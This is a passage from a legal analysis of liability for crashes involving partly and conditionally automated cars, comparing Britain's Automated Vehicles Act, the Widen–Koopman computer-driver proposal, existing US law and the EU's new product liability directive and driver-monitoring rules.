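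**Time.** An operator watching the road had enough time to respond, but one waiting for an alert had only 0.2 seconds, too little to do anything useful. The design was defensible only if operators watched the road all the time, so the case for Uber depends on the two remaining questions.

Uber recorded its operators' attention but hardly measured it. It gave Vasquez an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which could all be judged without checking where she looked. Measuring the wrong thing can also do harm. California requires companies to report how often their test cars hand control back to a human, and Koopman and Osyk (2019) point out that a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when it should hand over control.

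The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, or about 16 operators each. A supervisor could have watched five minutes of each operator's footage every week in about 80 minutes. If Vasquez's earlier shifts were like her last, five minutes would probably have been enough to catch her. Reviewing footage was the cheapest of the precautions that Uber left out, and its omission is the hardest to defend. Uber had less excuse than a carmaker, which might say that privacy or the number of its customers keeps it from studying each driver's record. Uber had a few hundred paid operators and a camera installed for the purpose, and it already knew that some of them used their phones.

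When testing resumed, Uber used a new camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. The supervisor had to review the video. The NTSB concluded only that using this system and a second operator "begins to address" the weak oversight. By then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where an operator's lapse was much less likely to kill anyone.

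## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and US proposals: assigning responsibility before the crash

In the cases so far, lawyers and prosecutors worked out who was responsible after somebody had been hurt, often years later. Britain has tried to settle much of the question in advance with its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The government decides which cars count as self-driving, and a named company answers for how each one drives. The person in the driving seat is mostly immune from prosecution for the car's mistakes. In the United States, William Widen and Philip Koopman want states to pass a statute with a similar aim, while Cassandra Burke Robertson thinks courts can already divide responsibility under existing law.

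### What Britain will authorise

The Secretary of State, the responsible minister, can authorise a car only if it passes a "self-driving test". The car must have a feature designed to drive it autonomously, and that feature must be able to do so safely and legally in the places and conditions named in the authorisation. A car travels autonomously only if nobody is controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Level 2 driver assistance fails this test because the driver has to watch the road. McGee, Banner and Huang would have been ordinary drivers under the British scheme.

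Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its maker or a software company, responsible for keeping the car up to standard. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, such as running a red light, the minister can fine the entity, order it to prevent a repeat, make it compensate road users or suspend the authorisation. The minister judges the car's behaviour as if it had a human driver about whose state of mind nothing could be proved. The minister therefore doesn't have to prove a guilty mind, a requirement that may have protected Uber after the Tempe crash.

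### The user-in-charge

The Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), contains the rules for the person in the car. A user-in-charge is someone in an authorised car who is in position to control it but is not doing so because the self-driving feature is on. That person is the driver when the feature is off.

The Act makes a user-in-charge immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car speeds or hits a cyclist, the user is not guilty of speeding or of careless or dangerous driving. But the immunity does not cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so a user who is drunk or unlicensed still breaks the law. It is also an offence to switch the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state.

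The Department for Transport's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, explained that users need not watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off if the car needs them to take over. They must stay awake and in the driving seat, and they may not use a mobile phone.

The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand". It starts a "transition period", by the end of which the user must take control. The minister has to set requirements that secure five things, as far as reasonably practicable:

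- anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the request, including people with disabilities;
- the period is long enough for the user to get ready and take control;
- the car keeps driving safely and legally during the period;
- the car gives another signal when the period ends;
- the car deals safely with a user who has not taken over.

The user's immunity ends with the transition period, unless the offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with a user who did not respond. The immunity also has smaller exceptions for unpaid tolls, for badly parked cars that the user chose to leave, and for users who tamper with the car to make the feature work where it is not authorised.

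A user who takes over during the period keeps their immunity for the results of what the car did earlier, unless their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. Someone who grabs the wheel a second before an unavoidable crash therefore commits no offence by failing to avoid it.

In court, users have to prove that they were in charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. They will usually need the car's log to do this. The minister can require companies to collect such data and share it, including with insurers.

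### The insurer pays first

The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires insurers to compensate people injured when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, even if the car was only partly the cause. The insurer can then claim against anyone else liable to the victims, such as the manufacturer. Victims do not have to prove a defect or wait while the insurer and the manufacturer argue about one.

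Bystanders in Britain already had much of this protection because drivers must carry insurance for injuries to other people. After the crash in Mara's Level 2 car, Tom could have collected from her insurer by showing that she was careless. The 2018 Act makes more difference when no human was careless, or when the injured person was in the driving seat, because it requires the insurer to compensate the insured person too.

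Users' compensation falls in proportion to their own fault, without the cut-off that leaves many injured American drivers with nothing. The insurer owes the person in charge nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate. An insurer may refuse to cover an insured person's injuries if they resulted directly from forbidden software changes, or from a missing update that the person knew or should have known was critical to safety.

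### The scheme in December 2026

Nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge yet. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the minister cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. Those principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government consulted on ten draft principles until 9 September 2026, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* by the law firm CMS. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). CMS expected the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027.

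Many details are still undecided, including the length of the transition period. TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reported that the government had promised to consult again, on the drafted rules, in the second half of 2026.

Rules for driverless taxis and buses came first. The government laid permit regulations for them before Parliament on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closed consultation*. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considered the criteria for allowing these services in London. A service with nobody in the driving seat will not test the rules on handing control to a user.

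### Widen and Koopman's computer driver

Widen, a law professor, and Koopman, the engineer who criticised Tesla's recall remedy, argue in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) that existing US law is a poor guide to when the person in an automated car is at fault, because the system is designed to leave part of the driving to that person. They expect that courts left to settle this alone would be slow and would reach different answers in different states.

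Koopman and Widen's central idea is a legal fiction, the "computer driver". A court would treat the driving system as a driver who can be negligent, and the maker would pay for its negligence. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, the computer driver is negligent if it takes less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. An average driver would be a more lenient standard. Koopman (2023) told a committee of Congress that average drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, a figure that includes people who are drunk or distracted.

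A negligence claim of this kind could be much simpler than a product claim. Tom would have to show that a careful driver would have braked for him, but he would not need an expert to analyze the monitoring system. Robertson quotes figures from Marchant and Bazzi showing that American courts and parties have resolved 5,000 to 12,000 negligence claims against drivers each year since 2000, but only 50 to 200 product claims against carmakers. If computers did most of the driving and every crash needed a product claim, the courts would have far more of these more expensive cases. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, would keep product liability for its more usual role.

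The proposed statute has four operating modes. The human drives in conventional mode, and the computer drives in autonomous mode. Testing mode is for cars under development, like Uber's in Tempe. Supervisory mode, in which a human oversees the computer, covers Level 2. Koopman describes two main rules for this mode, the "awkward middle" of the title. The car must have effective driver monitoring, and the human must intervene when a person in that position would reasonably know to do so.

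Under these rules, both the driver, McGee, and Tesla would have had to justify their conduct in *Benavides*. McGee could have seen the junction for about eleven seconds, so he should have known to brake. Tesla would have had to defend a monitoring system that a driver could satisfy by keeping a hand on the wheel while looking at the floor.

### The protected interval

Widen and Koopman would protect the human for part of the takeover period when a car hands control back. During that time the human could not be contributorily negligent, so nobody could reduce their compensation by blaming them for a slow response. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) turns the proposal into definitions and wording that a legislature could adopt.

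The usual benchmark for such an interval is ten seconds, which comes from United Nations Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems. According to the Department for Transport, a car under that regulation must give the person at least that long to respond, with visible and audible warnings, and must stop safely if they don't.

Widen and Koopman's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), an article for the legal news site Jurist, notes that no American state has adopted this standard. They treat the ten seconds as one possible grace period and ask whether it would always be enough. Even a reasonable driver might not be able to take control in time if the car has already put them in an unrecoverable position.

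In April 2026 a Missouri Senate committee was considering two bills, HB 2069 and HB 2208, that would make liability for automated vehicles cover both product defects and negligent operation. This is close to the idea of a computer driver, but the sponsors may not have worked from Widen and Koopman's draft. The free-market Reason Foundation called the change premature in *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) and argued that special liability rules were unnecessary for safety.

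### Robertson's case for existing law

*Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) argues that product liability and comparative fault already allow juries to divide responsibility, so carmakers are probably wrong under current law when they claim, as they often do, that drivers are fully responsible for any system they have to supervise. The *Benavides* jury divided responsibility the following year, putting a third of the fault on Tesla.

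Robertson also thinks the carmakers' position is unfair, partly because liability should fall on whoever can most easily avoid the harm. A carmaker can change a warning in all its cars at once, while each driver has to resist boredom on every trip.

Robertson also describes a "double bind" for drivers, in which makers encourage them to trust the system, then point to the small print when they trust it too much. In 2016, Tesla released a video that began with a statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". A Tesla engineer later testified that the company had staged the video to show abilities the car did not have. Robertson argues that customers who believed it had little reason to take the warnings seriously, because the warnings seemed to be written for cautious lawyers and regulators.

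Robertson recommends that courts judge the driver and the car as one system and consider software updates and the maker's continuing relationship with its customers. Buyers should also sue for fraud or breach of warranty when a maker exaggerates what its cars can do. Each buyer's loss may be small, but these claims can make exaggeration expensive before it injures anyone. The class action over Full Self-Driving is one such claim.

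### Four seconds' warning to a sleeping user

Suppose Mara now has a car with conditional automation (Level 3) and falls asleep while it drives her home on a motorway at 60 mph. People do fall asleep in less capable cars. Robertson describes a Tesla that German police followed for fifteen minutes in December 2022 at about 68 mph, while its driver lay back with his eyes apparently closed.

A camera in Mara's car has classed her as asleep for the past two minutes, but the car has not tried to wake her. Then it detects Tom's broken-down car ahead, issues a takeover request and carries on at the same speed. Four seconds later it hits Tom's car, injuring both Mara and Tom.

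In four seconds the car covered about 350 feet. On a dry road it could have stopped in roughly half that distance, so it had time to prevent the crash without Mara's help. The table assumes that Britain's transition period and the protected interval in Widen and Koopman's statute are each ten seconds.

| | Britain | Widen and Koopman | Existing US law, following Robertson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays Tom | Mara's insurer, which can then claim against the maker | The maker, for the computer driver's negligence | The maker and Mara, in shares set by a jury |
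| What Mara recovers | Her loss, minus a share for her own fault | Her loss, with no reduction for failing to take over | Her loss, minus her share of the fault, or nothing in some states if that share is large |
| Can prosecutors blame Mara for how the car drove? | Probably not | The state's criminal law decides | The state's criminal law decides |
| Does it matter that the car classed her as asleep? | Hardly, for her immunity | Hardly, within the ten seconds | Yes, as evidence of a defect |

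In Britain, Mara would probably be immune from prosecution, but this is uncertain because the Act does not make clear whether a sleeping person can be a user-in-charge. The Department for Transport writes that users must be awake, but the statutory definition requires only that they be "in position to exercise control". If that means being ready to drive, Mara would lose her immunity and might also have committed a new offence of using a car with nobody in position to control it, which carries up to life imprisonment if someone dies. But another section mentions a user who "moves so as no longer to be in position" to control the car, which suggests that "position" means where the person is sitting. In that case, Mara was still in charge and immune.

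This leaves the duty to stay awake rather weak. The obvious charges against a driver who falls asleep are careless and dangerous driving, and the Act treats both as offences arising from the way the car is driven. Mara is therefore immune from both until the transition period ends. The minister could close this gap by using an existing power to change how older traffic laws apply to users.

If the request had come twelve seconds before the crash, Mara's immunity would have ended two seconds before impact. She could still argue that the car had failed to deal safely with a user who did not respond, and its collision with Tom would be good evidence of that. Once she raised the issue, prosecutors would have to disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. Her risk of conviction would be higher if the car had stopped safely in its lane, as designed, and another driver had then hit it.

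In Mara's own claim against her insurer, a court could reduce her compensation because she was at fault for sleeping. It could not refuse her all compensation on the ground that she had switched the feature on when she was too tired, because the car's failure to brake was also a cause, so the accident was not wholly due to her.

Under Widen and Koopman's rules, Tom needs to show only that an attentive driver would have braked. Any protected interval longer than four seconds stops the maker from blaming Mara for not taking over, whether she was asleep or reading a book. The camera's classification would matter more after the interval, when a court could ask whether she should have responded. The maker would then struggle to argue that it reasonably relied on someone its own software had classed as asleep.

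That classification is most useful to Tom under existing US law, because he has to prove a defect. Two minutes was ample time for the car to sound an alarm, slow down and stop, and its software already had the information it needed. A jury might still put part of the fault on Mara for falling asleep.

The differences affect how much a maker gains by not knowing whether the driver is asleep. Under existing US law, a car that detects a sleeping driver and does nothing gives the plaintiff's lawyer excellent evidence, so a maker might be tempted to leave the detector out. Leaving it out would achieve much less under the other two schemes, because the insurer or the maker must pay for the car's bad driving whatever its sensors recorded about Mara.

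### Ten seconds and the slowest drivers

Any fixed interval is somewhat arbitrary. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, as Claims Journal (2017) reported. Although the drivers were awake and there was no emergency, handovers took from 2 to 26 seconds, according to Popular Science's *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars*. The researchers advised against designing for an average response time. Ten seconds would be generous for the fastest drivers but far too short for the slowest.

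The alternative is to ask in each case whether the person had enough time. This takes better account of differences between people but brings back the uncertainty that Widen and Koopman want to remove. It could also favour makers, because a draft UN regulation on automated driving sets no minimum time and leaves each maker to justify its own figure, according to the Department for Transport. A maker could then influence the standard by which courts judge its customers. A fixed minimum followed by a test of reasonableness would reduce both problems, since nobody could blame a user who had only four seconds, and a slow user could still explain why eleven were not enough.

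The department has asked whether Britain should set a number and whether a request should vary with the user. If requests did vary, a car that detected a sleeping user might have to start its alarm earlier.

However much notice a rule requires, a car will sometimes detect a hazard too late to give it. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 1,000 feet in ten seconds. A ten-second rule therefore in practice requires the car to handle sudden emergencies by itself, and a maker whose car cannot do this should not tell people they may look away.

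### Immunity and care

If the law protects users from blame, they may take less care. This is a smaller problem in a car that is allowed to drive itself than at Level 2, because the user may lawfully look away and has little to do except stay awake, sober and ready. Users also still have reason to take care, because they can be hurt in a crash and, in Britain, can lose part of their compensation. The car can do more than the threat of prosecution to keep them awake. If Mara's car had sounded an alarm as soon as its camera classed her as asleep, and stopped when she did not stir, Tom would probably have been safe. The 2024 Act does not require cars to detect sleep, but the minister could make that a condition of authorisation.

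Under Widen and Koopman's protected interval, Mara could sleep through a request and still collect her full loss, which may seem too generous. They want clear limits on contributory negligence because human-machine interaction is so complex that makers could otherwise use it to defend against deserving claims. That is a good reason not to blame Mara for failing to wake up in four seconds, but a weaker reason to ignore the two minutes she had already slept. A legislature could treat the two separately.

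### Drivers left outside

The British protections don't cover people who use driver assistance, although far more people use it than use conditional automation. Mukherjee and colleagues cite estimates that between 46.5% and 85% of new American cars in 2022 had Level 2 systems. They also quote a 2018 NHTSA warning that a very capable Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may seem the same to an average driver. In Britain, two drivers could soon make the same mistake in cars that feel alike, and only one of them would be immune.

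The line exists because a Level 2 driver has agreed to watch the road, and immunity would remove a reason to do it. But it also gives makers a reason to keep their products at Level 2. A company that seeks authorisation accepts continuing duties and the risk of fines, while a company that sells an equally capable feature as driver assistance leaves its customers responsible for the driving. Koopman's video *Defining a Computer Driver for Automated Vehicle Accountability* (2023) presents the computer driver partly as an answer to this problem, because the maker would owe a duty of care at Level 2 as well.

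The duty to intervene in supervisory mode would still need careful limits. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that people may need tens of seconds to respond to a complex situation that calls for thought. If a Level 2 car suddenly steers towards a barrier, as Walter Huang's did six seconds before impact, a driver watching the road may be able to correct it quickly. In a confusing work zone, six seconds might not be enough to work out what the car is doing wrong.

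## European Union law: the user's mistake as part of product safety

Britain's new protections apply only when a car is driving itself. European Union law leaves the prosecution of drivers to member states, but it covers driver assistance through equipment rules and product liability. The equipment rules require new cars to detect drowsy and distracted drivers. Under a new product liability law, makers are expected to design for people whose concentration lapses.

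*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains the European Union's liability rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve. This one replaces a 1985 directive that will still apply to older cars, so courts will use both for years.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the standard is what the general public may fairly demand, regardless of what buyers believe. Tom would not have to propose a better design than the one in Mara's car. Pointing to a rival's better system would not be enough to win his case, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

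Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), courts deciding whether a product is defective have to consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented it, its reasonably foreseeable use and any recall. A recall is relevant but does not create a presumption that the product was defective, according to the recitals, which explain the directive's articles and guide courts in applying them.

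Under the recitals, warnings also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. That would weaken carmakers' argument that the driver was warned, which has worked well for them in the United States, including in *Banner*. A European court could consider a notice like the one Jeremy Banner accepted, but would still have to decide whether the car was safe enough for people who ignore such notices.

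Foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", and the recitals give the example of a person who loses concentration while operating machinery. Mara's lapse seems to fit, although the maker could reply that facing the back seat for fourteen seconds is unreasonable. The maker could also cite another recital, which links foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Holding a phone at the wheel is illegal in most of Europe, so the claim against the maker would be harder if Mara had been doing that. Tom's best answer is that the EU now requires a distraction warning in every new car, and lawmakers are unlikely to have required one if they thought distraction was unforeseeable.

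If a product is meant solely to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, its failure to do so counts towards a finding of defect. Tom could argue that this rule covers a distraction warning that fails to sound while the driver reaches behind her.

### Software that the maker can still change

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs in the car or on a remote server. A car stays within its maker's control for as long as the maker can send it updates. A maker can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the cause was software under its control or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If an update moved Mara's chime from ten seconds to twenty-five, the maker would be liable for the change as if it had sold the car that way.

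American law distinguishes between cars sold before and after the maker learns of a form of misuse. Under the directive, this distinction also matters less, because a European court judging safety considers when the car left the maker's control, which for a connected car may be years after the sale.

Makers can also argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. According to the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under the maker's control, not what the maker actually knew. A maker therefore gains little by choosing not to study how its customers drive. It is less clear whether "accessible" knowledge includes lockout records stored only in the cars.

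The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, and the recital on missing updates is mainly about cybersecurity. A maker would argue that stricter driver monitoring is an improvement, not something needed to maintain safety. Tom can avoid that dispute if the chime was already set to sound too late when the maker sold the car.

The law also treats a car as a new product if an update increases the risk and changes the car's performance or purpose in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee. The usual ten-year limit on claims then starts again. An update next year that added hands-free driving to a 2024 car might meet this test, and the owner could argue that the new directive now covers the car.

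### Evidence and presumptions

Tom still has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. But once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The maker may have to compile documents for the purpose and present them in a form a non-specialist can follow. Claimants in many European countries do not already get the extensive disclosure that American plaintiffs do. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the reform, notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond its existing rules.

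Makers can ask for evidence too. If Mara sued over her own injuries, the maker could request her phone records if it showed that it needed them for its defence.

A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm.

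The maker can rebut each presumption. The last one would not help Tom, because Mara's car worked as its engineers intended. It would have been more likely to help Walter Huang's family, because his car steered itself towards a concrete barrier.

Once Tom has proved a defect, the directive also requires the court to presume that it caused his injury if the injury is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect in question". In *Benavides*, by contrast, the plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that George McGee would probably not have hit the Tahoe in an ordinary car. Tom could argue that weak driver monitoring typically leads to collisions with bystanders, leaving the maker to show that Mara would have hit him anyway. The maker would answer that distracted drivers hit people in every kind of car, so the injury is typical of distraction and not of the defect. European courts have yet to decide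 between these arguments.

Finally, if a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its effect because the technology is so complex, the claimant needs to show only that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. According to the recitals, national laws often require a high degree of probability, so this presumption may lower the standard for European claimants to roughly the "more likely than not" that American plaintiffs already have to meet. Someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works to show that proof is too difficult.

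### The driver's share of the blame

Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce what the maker owes the victim if the product was defective. The recitals give hackers as an example, but the wording also covers a driver who injures a bystander. The victim's own fault may reduce or remove the maker's liability. The 1985 directive had the same rule, so the rule also applies to older cars.

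Suppose Tom's losses are €1 million and a court considers Mara 67% responsible and the maker 33%, the same split the *Benavides* jury chose for McGee and Tesla. The table compares Article 13 with a rule that limits the maker's liability to its own share.

| | Article 13 | Maker pays only its own share |
|---|---|---|
| Tom can collect from the maker | €1,000,000 | €330,000 |
| Tom has to seek from Mara or her insurer | €0 | €670,000 |
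| Maker's final cost if Mara's insurer pays her share | €330,000 | €330,000 |
| Maker's final cost if nobody pays Mara's share | €1,000,000 | €330,000 |

The third row holds only if national law lets the maker recover Mara's share, and the directive leaves that to each country. Where national law allows this, the two rules can cost the maker the same amount. But if Mara can't pay, the maker bears the loss under Article 13, while Tom bears it under the other rule.

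This risk is smaller in Europe than in the United States, because EU law requires drivers to carry liability insurance with cover well above €1 million. Tom would usually collect from Mara's insurer and might never sue the maker. The directive lets an insurer that has taken over a victim's rights bring the claim instead, so insurers may sue carmakers more often than victims do.

A maker sued by Tom has less reason to spend money proving how careless Mara was, because raising her share from 67% to 90% would not reduce what he could collect. The maker would do better to argue that the car was not defective. The rule applies only after a court has found a defect, and the company is better able than Tom to pursue Mara for her share, so the rule is less harsh than it may seem on a company that played a small part in a crash.

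If Mara herself had suffered the €1 million loss, the court could reduce her claim by 67%, to €330,000. The directive does not prescribe a method for the reduction, so national courts could also reject her claim entirely. It has no fixed cut-off at 50% fault, as many American states do. A passenger in her car, like Tom, could claim the full loss.

The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages. On the *Benavides* figures, Tesla would have owed the victims $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, but not the $200 million in punitive damages.

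### Three countries ready by late summer

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

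The delays matter because a directive binds states, not private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, Tom could not enforce Article 9 or Article 10 directly against a carmaker. He would have to rely on existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national wording allows.

National laws may also differ after they take effect, although the directive generally forbids states from being stricter or more lenient. Reed Smith found that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the directive permits, while Germany keeps that defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed an easier test than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

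### Warnings for drowsy and distracted drivers

The equipment rules come from a 2019 EU vehicle safety regulation, which required each warning first in newly approved models and two years later in every new car.

| Warning | New models from | All new cars from |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness and attention | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Distraction | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |

The European Commission justified the drowsiness rule by citing an estimate that fatigue causes 10% to 25% of road crashes in Europe. It said drivers mostly lose alertness on long journeys at constant speed, and it exempted vehicles designed for no more than 70 km/h. People are also most likely to use driver assistance on these journeys, but a warning based on the driver's steering, like Ford's, cannot detect someone who dozes off while the car steers.

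United Nations rules, which European authorities use to approve cars, cover the driver-assistance systems themselves. The 15-second limit for a hands-off alert in Tesla's European cars came from an older rule on steering systems. UN Regulation 171, written for Level 2 systems and in force since September 2024, requires the car to check that the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and stop if the driver still does not respond.

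Mara's car, which had no camera and waited twenty-five seconds to chime, would probably not be approved under the newer rule. But a warning that works as required can still fail to restore the driver's attention, as in the Philadelphia crash.

### Observing the driver without keeping a record

The same regulation limits what the two warning systems may do with the data they collect. They may not continuously record or retain more than they need, they must delete the data immediately after processing, and nobody outside the system may have access to them. The European Commission's drowsiness rule requires the system to work without biometric information such as facial recognition. The Commission's distraction rule allows the system to use a camera in the car but forbids it to identify the driver.

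These limits exist for good reasons. A history of where someone looks on every journey would interest insurers, employers and the police, and most drivers have no real choice about carrying the equipment. But that history can also be the best evidence of what happened before a crash. After the San Antonio crash, stored gaze data contradicted the Ford driver's account. If a car had only a European warning system that deleted its data as required, a court might have to rely on the driver's account alone.

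Missing data can leave a maker unable to prove that its car sounded warnings, or a driver unable to prove that it didn't. Event data recorders fill part of the gap by storing information from just before, during and after a collision, though they may show when the driver braked without showing where she was looking. When the European Commission added a UN standard for recorders in lorries and buses, it gave the purpose as helping member states analyse road safety, not helping courts decide individual claims.

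The duty to disclose evidence does not solve this problem, because it covers only evidence that the maker has, and the directive does not change data protection law. A court should not presume a defect because a maker deleted data that the law required it to delete. But according to the recitals, a court should presume that a car was defective if the car cannot log information about its operation that the law requires it to log.

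Tom's claim about the late chime would not need Mara's data, because the software would show when the chime was due. A claim like the one about McGee's 23 lockouts would be harder, because it relies on one driver's history. The limits apply to the compulsory warning systems and do not expressly mention driver assistance. A maker could argue that a lockout count belongs to the driver-assistance system, which needs it to work. That argument is plausible for a bare count but weaker for stored gaze data, especially if one camera serves both systems.

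Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by letting cars keep a few seconds of data on gaze direction and warnings, but no images, after a serious crash. A court could then decide who may see the data. It would help explain a single crash, but would not identify a driver with a long record of inattention.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) also has a general rule on human supervision. Article 14 requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible during use. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The aim is to reduce risks from foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use.

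If this applied to Mara's car, a manual telling her to pay attention would not be enough, because the duty falls on the system's designers. But awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since McGee knew he had to watch the road and looked away anyway. Article 14 also leaves open how long a person can supervise and who checks whether they are doing it, questions that mattered greatly in the Uber crash.

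The AI Act leaves ordinary cars to the EU's vehicle regulations, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. The Act amends those regulations so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI systems that serve as safety components. Carmakers will have to follow those rules, but Article 14 sets no deadline for writing them.

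An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave other industries more time to comply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. Article 14 will still not directly bind carmakers after either date.

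### Breaking a safety rule, and complying with one

A claimant's case can be much easier to prove if the product broke a safety rule. If a maker sold Mara's car in 2027 without a working distraction warning, Tom could show that the car broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent crashes by distracted drivers. The court would presume that the car was defective, and might then presume that the defect caused his injury. The rule must be meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, however. Keeping gaze data for too long would break a rule meant to protect Mara's privacy, so it would not help Tom prove that the car was dangerous. Failing to meet Article 14 would not create the presumption of a defect either, as long as that article does not bind carmakers.

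Compliance helps a maker much less. Courts must consider the relevant safety rules when deciding how much safety people may expect, so a maker can cite its approval as evidence. But it has a complete defence only if it proves that the defect was "due to compliance" with a legal requirement. If a rule requires an alert within 15 seconds, a maker that waits the full 15 seconds complies, but the rule does not force it to wait that long, because an alert after five seconds would also comply.

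This defence is most likely to matter when the maker relies on the privacy limits. Suppose Tom argues that Mara's car should have suspended the feature for a month after repeated lockouts, and the maker answers that it had to delete the records. If a court agreed that the law required the deletion, the maker would have a strong defence to that part of the claim. Tom could still argue that the car should have chimed earlier, or slowed down when Mara did not respond, since neither requires storing records about her.
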